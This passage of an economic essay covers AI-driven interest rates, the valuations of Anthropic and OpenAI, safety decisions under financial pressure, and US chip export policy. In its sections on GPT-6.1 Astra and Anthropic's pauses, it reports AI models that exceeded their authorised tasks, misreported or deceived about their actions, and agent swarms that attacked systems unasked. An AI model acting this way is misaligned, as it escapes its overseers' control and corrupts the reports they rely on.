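The rule also has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. If AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, an extra dollar may be as useful to people after they become rich as it was before, and they would still want to save. The same could happen if people care only about having more than their neighbors. In both cases, expected abundance would leave interest rates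 unchanged.

### Higher rates in 2026

Long-term real rates are no longer so low. The real yield on 30-year American government bonds, the yearly return after inflation to someone who buys at the current price, reached 3.02 percent on August 20, 2026, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026). It had mostly stayed below 2 percent since 2010. The ten-year real yield was 2.91 percent on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that higher real yields, not higher expected inflation, accounted for most of the rise in ten-year rates between February and September.

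In the table, a rate of 3 percent corresponds to a 25 percent chance of AI abundance. But rates can also rise because governments borrow more. Heavy borrowing to build data centers would raise them too, even if lenders did not believe that AI abundance was coming. A Reuters columnist suggests that bond markets may finally be adjusting to AI spending plans, but notes that expensive oil has made the move larger.

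*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) looks for the cause of an earlier rise. Christensen and Rudebusch estimate that the neutral real rate, the short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances have passed, has risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. They added up the rate's changes in the three-day periods around different kinds of news. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI news, and they call the overall increase a puzzle. Their data end in 2025, so the cause of the 2026 rise remains open.

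Central bankers disagree about the theory as well. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who raised his estimate of the neutral rate partly because he expects higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, thinks AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

If Barr is right, believing that abundance is coming weakens the case for waiting for it. If the real interest rate rose from 2 to 3 percent, companies and governments that use market rates to judge projects would give results 30 years away about a quarter less weight, even if nobody had become more impatient.

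### Bond yields around new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested how investors react when AI improves. In the July 2026 version, they track US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If a release makes investors expect abundance sooner, the Ramsey rule implies that yields should rise.

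Yields fell instead. The average drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and it lasted about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the drop was unlikely to be due to chance, even after they corrected for testing many bonds at once. Over 30 days on either side, the corrected result was too weak to rule out chance.

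Andrews and Farboodi also used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, to separate the releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought good news about progress. They did not rise around the other 13, possibly because even these releases made people slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2040.

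In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in growth would total almost 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid progress in AI led investors to expect growth to be that much slower, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves turn to other explanations.

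### Growth that bond buyers do not share

One explanation is that investors expect the gains to go to a small group. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, models an economy in which AI automates most human labor. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, wealth moves to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less.

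The Ramsey rule gives the same result if g is the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, someone who expects their consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year will lend at a real rate of zero, no matter how fast the economy grows.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, offers some indirect evidence that the distribution of AI's gains affects yields. Yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers can run or rent out, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This could be because open models might spread the gains more widely. But the two kinds of model also come from different companies, and investors may have been reacting to that.

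Expected inequality could also push interest rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an earlier paper by Maresca, assumes that each household's share of the automated economy will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent. AI companies are similarly racing to improve their position before the abundance comes.

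Another possible explanation for why yields fall on good news about AI is that faster growth would improve the government's finances. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, because investors would worry less about the deficit. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against an American default, which ought to get cheaper if this were the main reason.

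### Why a confident minority may not move the market

Some people in the AI industry expect much faster growth than bond prices imply. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's expectations. One possible reason is that people with these expectations cannot easily bet enough money to move rates.

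Suppose a fund expects real rates to rise sharply and bets against 30-year bonds that make a single payment at the end. It puts up $20 of its own money for every $100 of bonds. If yields rise by 1 point, the fund makes about $26. If they fall by 1 point first, it loses about $35, which is more than it put up, and its lenders will close the bet. The fund could therefore go broke in 2027 even if its forecast for 2040 is correct. Betting on extinction makes even less sense, since nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

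Bond prices may therefore reflect the views of cautious investors with a lot of money more than those of the people who know most about AI. But knowing a lot about AI does not make someone a good judge of economic growth, so the market could still be right.

### Anthropic's valuation

Share prices suggest that investors have considerable confidence in distant AI profits. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each when it listed in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its value was $2.01 trillion when trading opened and about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By December 2 it had fallen to $1.4 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). Anthropic had made an operating loss of $567 million in its latest quarter, so investors were paying for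 future profits.

Suppose the company pays shareholders nothing for ten years, issues no new shares, and then trades at 25 times its yearly profit. To justify a value of $1.4 trillion today at a required return of 10 percent, it must be worth $1.4 trillion × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ $3.6 trillion in ten years, which would require a yearly profit of about $145 billion by then.

| Required yearly return | Value needed in ten years | Yearly profit needed |
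|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.3 trillion | $91 billion |
| 10% | $3.6 trillion | $145 billion |
| 15% | $5.7 trillion | $227 billion |
| 20% | $8.7 trillion | $347 billion |

The last row is probably too low. A price of 25 times earnings makes sense at a 10 percent required return if the company pays out all its profit and that profit grows by 6 percent a year forever. Investors who still required 20 percent would pay only about seven times earnings for the same growth, so the company would need a yearly profit of about $1.2 trillion.

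Doubt changes the figures as much as impatience does. If investors require a 10 percent return but think there is an even chance that the company will end up worthless, it must earn about $290 billion a year if it succeeds. It would have to earn the same amount if they were sure of success but required 18 percent. Changes in the price can be more informative than its level. On the table's assumptions, for impatience alone to explain a fall from $2.01 trillion to $1.4 trillion in two weeks, the required return would have had to jump from 10 to 14 percent. It is much more likely that investors changed their minds about the profits, or that the first buyers were too enthusiastic.

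A high share price may reflect demand for insurance rather than optimism. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, models investors who buy AI shares to insure against losing their livelihoods to AI. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Investors might therefore pay a high price for shares that would do well if AI took their livelihoods, even if they hope that never happens.

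Companies' spending is another sign of what they expect. The five largest American technology companies put $380 billion into capital investments in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Taking that risk suggests great confidence, though fear of rivals could also explain some of the spending.

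### Private gains and shared gains

A company's shares are worth only what its owners can expect to keep. If AI finds a cure for a common cancer and competition drives the price down to the cost of making it, patients get nearly all the benefit and shareholders get almost none. Anthropic's valuation therefore shows that investors will pay for one company's distant profits, but not that they value the benefits AI may bring to everyone else.

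The difference matters because a race can increase one company's profits while putting everyone else's gains at risk. Suppose racing would add $1 trillion to a company's expected profits in 15 years but cut the rest of society's expected benefits that year by $10 trillion. If the company's investors would have received 1 percent of the lost benefits, they lose $100 billion and gain $1 trillion, for a net gain of $900 billion. That gain is worth $215 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent and $578 billion at 3 percent, so more patient investors would pay more for a race that leaves society far worse off.

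Investors who own shares in several AI companies have less to gain from the race. If $950 billion of the extra profit came at the expense of rivals, people who owned all the companies would gain only $50 billion while still losing $100 billion of the wider benefits, so they would want the companies to slow down. Some investors own shares in competing developers, including one whom Dina quotes on the valuations of both Anthropic and OpenAI. But even an investor who owned every AI company would bear only a small part of the harm to everyone else, and would support a race whose profits came from the public instead of from rivals.

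## What AI companies did under financial pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to much the same customers, but by late 2026 OpenAI was struggling to raise money while Anthropic had far more than it was spending. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI did not consistently take more risks with safety than Anthropic, though that would be expected if a shortage of cash makes companies race.

### OpenAI's deadline to restructure

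OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Four years later it added a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits, at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary. The cap was a plan for sharing the payoff from AI abundance, which looked very distant at the time.

New investors wanted ordinary shares. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors reclaim their money if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

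OpenAI could hardly ignore the second deadline. It spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, and took in $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. The $21 billion shortfall was almost exactly what OpenAI stood to lose by missing the deadline.

OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, two months before its deadline. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits and gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the shares. The table compares the two arrangements, using an invented cap of $100 billion on investors' combined profits.

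| Eventual value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | $20 billion | $31 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with shares than under the caps on investors' returns if the company is a modest success, and much worse if AI brings anything like abundance. The actual caps were more complicated than this comparison suggests, and each new round of investment would have added to the total investors could claim. OpenAI might also never have become so valuable without the money the change to shares brought in.

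The nonprofit also obtained a right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Investors who discount steeply would not have minded granting it, because at a discount rate of 25 percent, a dollar due in 15 years is worth only 2 cents today.

The need for cash explains the timing of OpenAI's restructuring well, but not why the nonprofit kept control of the business. OpenAI had planned to end that control, but abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge it.

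### How long OpenAI's money might last

OpenAI's cash burn has grown since then. Dina reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. In July it had told investors to expect a total burn of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, or nearly $56 billion a year.

Investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI raised $122 billion early in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but too few investors were interested. It cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and delayed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

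By early December, OpenAI had secured about $11 billion. One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that none of their wealthy clients had shown any interest (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). Borrowing is also expensive for OpenAI because the major agencies have not given it a credit rating.

As a private company, OpenAI does not have to publish its cash balance, so outsiders can only estimate from what it has raised how long its money will last. Large investors often pay in installments, so the estimates below add the $11 billion to whatever part of the $122 billion investors have paid, then subtract the $45 billion burned in 2026.

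| Part of the $122 billion paid by the end of 2026 | Cash left | Runway at $40 billion a year | Runway at $75 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $88 billion | 26 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters | $57.5 billion | 17 months | 9 months |
| Half | $27 billion | 8 months | 4 months |

The last column shows what could happen if revenue falls short of the forecast. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue will triple to about $105 billion. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and costs stayed the same, the company would burn $75 billion. The estimates exclude any cash OpenAI had at the start of 2026, which would lengthen its runway, and any debts it must repay, which would shorten it.

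On most of these figures, OpenAI has enough money to last until a listing in the first half of 2027. But it would have little time to recover if the listing failed, and two investors told the *Financial Times* that the company might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion. OpenAI therefore depends heavily on what investors think of it over the next few months.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

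OpenAI was still looking for that money when it had to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October 2026. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. OpenAI needed to impress investors, so it had an obvious reason to release the model.

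OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. One test measured whether it stayed within its authorized task, and the other measured whether it reported its actions accurately, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

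OpenAI probably lost little by the decision. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before, so customers already had new models to use. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, only about a month after the shelved model's planned release.

Even a company that cared only about money might have made the same choice. OpenAI takes in about $3.3 billion a month. If the new model had raised revenue by 5 percent for one month, it would have brought in about $170 million more. If a scandal over a deceptive model took 5 percent off OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, its owners would lose $62.5 billion. Shelving the model would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a scandal by even 0.3 percentage points.

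That chance would have seemed real in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents, connected with OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A second incident just before a listing would have been very expensive. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product for customers who want to leave it running unattended.

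*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the company had also paused development of other models over similar concerns. That makes it less likely that the decision was purely for show. But Jackson argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. OpenAI's financial incentives could easily have favored release, which supports that argument. If the company had had no other new models to sell and only a few months of cash, it would have had much more to lose by waiting.

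### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic weakened its best-known safety commitment even though it had no such shortage of cash. It had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model would be safe. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a more flexible system, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

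Anthropic can hardly have been running out of money, since by October it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, according to its prospectus (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Investors might still have disliked a rule that could suddenly stop the company's main work, but rivalry is the simpler explanation and the one Anthropic gave. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a firm has less reason to slow down if its rival will race regardless.

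An Anthropic board member said that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens but knows that he will then want to steer toward them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast. A company that expects to find a future model too valuable to stop training has the same reason to commit in advance to stopping. Anthropic made the promise when dangerous capabilities were some way off and withdrew it as they came closer, as present bias would predict.

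A patient company might also have withdrawn the promise to pause. If it learned that its rivals would not stop, and believed they were less careful, it could conclude that pausing alone would give them the lead. Patience does not help a company decide whether to keep the promise, because the arguments on both sides concern long-term consequences.

In the same month, Anthropic accepted a large cost over a different principle. It refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company now warns investors of serious harm to its reputation however the resulting court cases end. Giving in would have been easier for a company interested only in near-term sales,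 although some employees and customers may have preferred it to refuse.

Despite dropping the pledge, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after its models took unauthorized actions during security tests, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that each reassigned team had to meet security standards before returning to its old job.

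A pause that Anthropic chooses at the time is less useful to a rival than one it has promised, because the rival cannot plan around a decision that Anthropic has yet to make. OpenAI could have planned around a firm rule for when Anthropic would stop, and perhaps adopted the same rule.

### Who controls Anthropic

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's governance as "novel". Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and its directors must balance this purpose against the interests of shareholders and others affected by its actions.

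The prospectus separates votes from money by creating several classes of shares.

| Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits from these shares |
|---|---|---|
| Public investors (Class A) | One vote per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| Mainly strategic business partners (Class N) | None in ordinary votes | Yes |
| The seven co-founders (Class F) | 50.1% | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
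| Other employees (Class E) | Certain limited matters | None |

An impatient shareholder cannot take over the company or dismiss its leaders, because the founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, chooses most of the board. In Stein's model of managers who watch the share price, this kind of protection lowers the return they require from investments that outsiders cannot see.

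Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but he thinks it is meant for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic's time horizon therefore depends largely on what its founders and employees want. Many of them also own ordinary shares, so the share price affects their wealth.

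Investors can also apply pressure by refusing to buy. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the stock. Anthropic did go public at $1.5 trillion rather than the $2 trillion first expected, but investors were becoming warier of AI companies generally, as OpenAI's trouble raising money shows.

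Anthropic may need those investors again. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal almost 12 years of sales at that pace. The money Anthropic has today is enough only if the company keeps growing quickly.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

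A prospectus must warn buyers about anything that could seriously harm the business. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. They include the possibility that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan also quotes a passage in which Anthropic says its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The company adds that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are.

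These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic puts safety ahead of profit. Shareholders who lose money can sue a company that hid a serious risk, so a lawyer would recommend the warnings whatever the founders believed. Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down the danger. He finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

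On his reading, Anthropic's main plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He concludes that Anthropic will do nothing on its own to slow development except admit outside evaluators. Investor pressure explains this language well, since a company selling shares wants to look profitable and normal. It is less certain that the language describes what Anthropic will do, because the company announced a delay of its own within five weeks.

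Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic's high valuation should make it more careful about accidents it would have to pay for. Removing a 2 percent chance of a $500 billion accident would be worth only $400 million to the owners of the hypothetical $20 billion developer described earlier, but $10 billion to the owners of a company valued at $1.4 trillion, which could lose the full $500 billion. The difference in valuation would hardly matter for a disaster that killed most of humanity, because either company could pay for only a tiny part of the harm.

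### Amodei's call to slow down

In the September essay that described the swarm incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a slower pace. His reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that he feared a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take only the first step by itself. That step later became part of the White House's accord with AI companies. Amodei said some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

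The essay is relevant here because Amodei expects abundance soon and still wants to spend an extra year or two on safety. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

Those figures allow a rough test of how patient someone must be to agree with him. The test assumes that AI brings either abundance or a disaster that leaves nothing, that the chance of disaster is 25 percent, and that slowing down delays abundance by the same amount of time. The table shows by how many percentage points the risk must fall to make the delay worthwhile.

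| Delay | 3% discount rate | 10% discount rate | 25% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| One year | 2.3 | 7.9 | 21.3 |
| Two years | 4.6 | 16.6 | Never worthwhile |

If a two-year delay cut the risk from 25 to 12.5 percent, someone with a discount rate of 3 percent would easily accept it. Someone with a rate of 10 percent would refuse it, but would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by 8 points. At a discount rate of 25 percent, a two-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk. People who agree about the danger may therefore disagree about pacing because their discount rates differ. The calculation leaves out rivals and gives no extra weight to avoiding human extinction.

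### How rivals and critics responded

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Axios had reported on September 1, before the essay appeared, that the leading companies were signing a joint letter about "pacing", but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

OpenAI has financial reasons to support a joint slowdown. If it slowed down alone, it could lose its place just before it needs to raise money, like the invented company Alder. A joint slowdown would avoid that and reduce its spending on training. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that a costly race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Altman's reply does not show that OpenAI would sign a binding agreement, because expressing support does not commit the company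 to anything.

Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says but puts his commercial ambitions first. He observes that each proposal would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and already did much of the testing it wanted the law to require. Amodei, he writes, "is not worried enough to delay going public". With $131 billion on hand, Anthropic did not urgently need the listing to pay its bills, which supports Karpf's point. But postponing the listing would not by itself have made any model safer.

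Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company can remain independent. They would sit beside engineers who earn several times as much, and many would eventually want jobs at the company. Bank supervisors can do similar work because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without such backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. This weakens the case for inspections as a substitute for patience, since rivals who cannot trust the inspectors have little reason to hold back.

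### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic slowed down a little at the end of November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks for its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei, the CEO, called the delay "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

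He has a point, because if Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay could use up half of it. The company also said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready by January. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

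A company under investor pressure would be expected to avoid delays, or to accept only those that cost little. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much Anthropic's delay cost, because the computers meant for training can do other useful work in the meantime. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but the rise gives some reason to doubt that shareholders would have forbidden the delay.

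Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and *The Straits Times* links the difference to investor pressure and the need to keep up with rivals.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a new model doubled the speed of research, Anthropic would lose half a day of progress for each day it waited to use the model. A 14-day wait would reduce its progress over six months by about a week's worth, or 4 percent. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it by 16 to 25 percent. The real losses would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

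Anthropic's 14-day wait does not prove that the company or its shareholders are impatient. Amodei proposed a 90-day wait in an essay about rules for the whole industry, and a company that waited that long would fall behind unless its rivals did too. Even a company with no shareholders might choose 14 days for itself and 90 for everyone. Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and whether it does will be a better test of its intentions.

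In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing these steps, Amodei (2026) offers belief in the mission as another explanation. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that a leading company can draw others into what he calls a "race to the top" on safety. He rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

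Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing at a cost and sometimes has not. He also argues that staying ahead encourages others to race toward superintelligence, whatever its effect on their safety practices. Belief in the mission can therefore lead a company to accept a delay or to conclude that the world needs it to win.

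### With and without cash

The two companies' finances differ enormously, but their records on safety are fairly similar.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | No published balance, perhaps $27–88 billion at the end of 2026 | $131 billion before its listing |
| Cash flow | $45 billion burned in 2026 (expected) | $3.9 billion gained in the first half of 2026 |
| Operating loss in the third quarter | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
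| New money | $11 billion secured of the $20 billion sought, listing postponed | Record listing in November |
| Work held back | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused other models | Paused training in the summer, then delayed pretraining |
| Commitment weakened | Cap on investors' profits | Pledge to pause |

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models within weeks of each other in the summer and fall of 2026, after their systems had behaved dangerously. That timing suggests that the incidents influenced these decisions more than either company's finances did. But two companies are too few to rule out an effect of finances. Anthropic might have skipped its six-week delay if it had faced OpenAI's bills, and OpenAI might have been more cautious with Anthropic's money.

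Financial pressure most clearly affected OpenAI's profit cap. Investors tied a sum of money to a deadline, and OpenAI met the deadline by giving up most of the nonprofit's claim on very large future profits. None of the safety decisions is linked so directly to money. The need for cash may therefore have had more influence on who will own the abundance payoff than on how carefully companies approach it.

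Finances could still determine what kind of slowdown each company would accept. OpenAI would benefit from an agreement that let every developer spend less on computing. Anthropic is richer but has promised to buy about $800 billion of computing, so an agreement that slowed its sales while those contracts continued could leave it, rather than OpenAI, short of cash.

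## What governments did about AI under political deadlines

A binding slowdown for all AI developers would require governments to keep their promises for years, and American AI policy has rarely lasted that long. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

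Biden's officials had also issued the AI diffusion rule a week before he left office. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced American chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and rivals such as China could buy none. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

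A government about to leave office has less reason to avoid writing a demanding rule because its successor will have to enforce it, much as Blake argued about investment agreements. But officials had been working on chip controls for years, and the end of a term is a natural deadline for unfinished work. Trump's officials also objected to the rule itself, which they thought would burden American companies and offend friendly countries.

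### Chip sales to China

The United States has tried since 2022 to keep the best AI chips out of China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has repeatedly lost and regained permission to sell less powerful chips there.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
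| July 2025 | The administration agrees to allow H20 sales again, and later asks for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the much more powerful H200, with 25% going to the government |
| November 2026 | New rules restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, and Nvidia stops selling the H200 to China |

Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Chinese government was also holding back. It approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August, case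 by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the third quarter, then told investors on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them. The government's 25 percent share of those sales would have been about $600 million.

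Nvidia's decision came a week after its co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang 2026) describes the rule that came out a few days later. Data centers abroad that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licenses, because the government thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted.

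Allowing H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue looks short-sighted, but there was a long-term argument for it. Huang had said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese developers who relied on American chips might also have been slower to replace them. We cannot tell from the sales alone whether that argument or the money persuaded Trump.

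It is also unclear who makes the policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that Kessler runs, issued the November rule but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had openly disagreed with the commerce secretary about chip restrictions, though he played this down afterward, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A foreign government relying on an American promise therefore has to predict the outcome of disputes between departments as well as elections.

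### What an unreliable promise is worth

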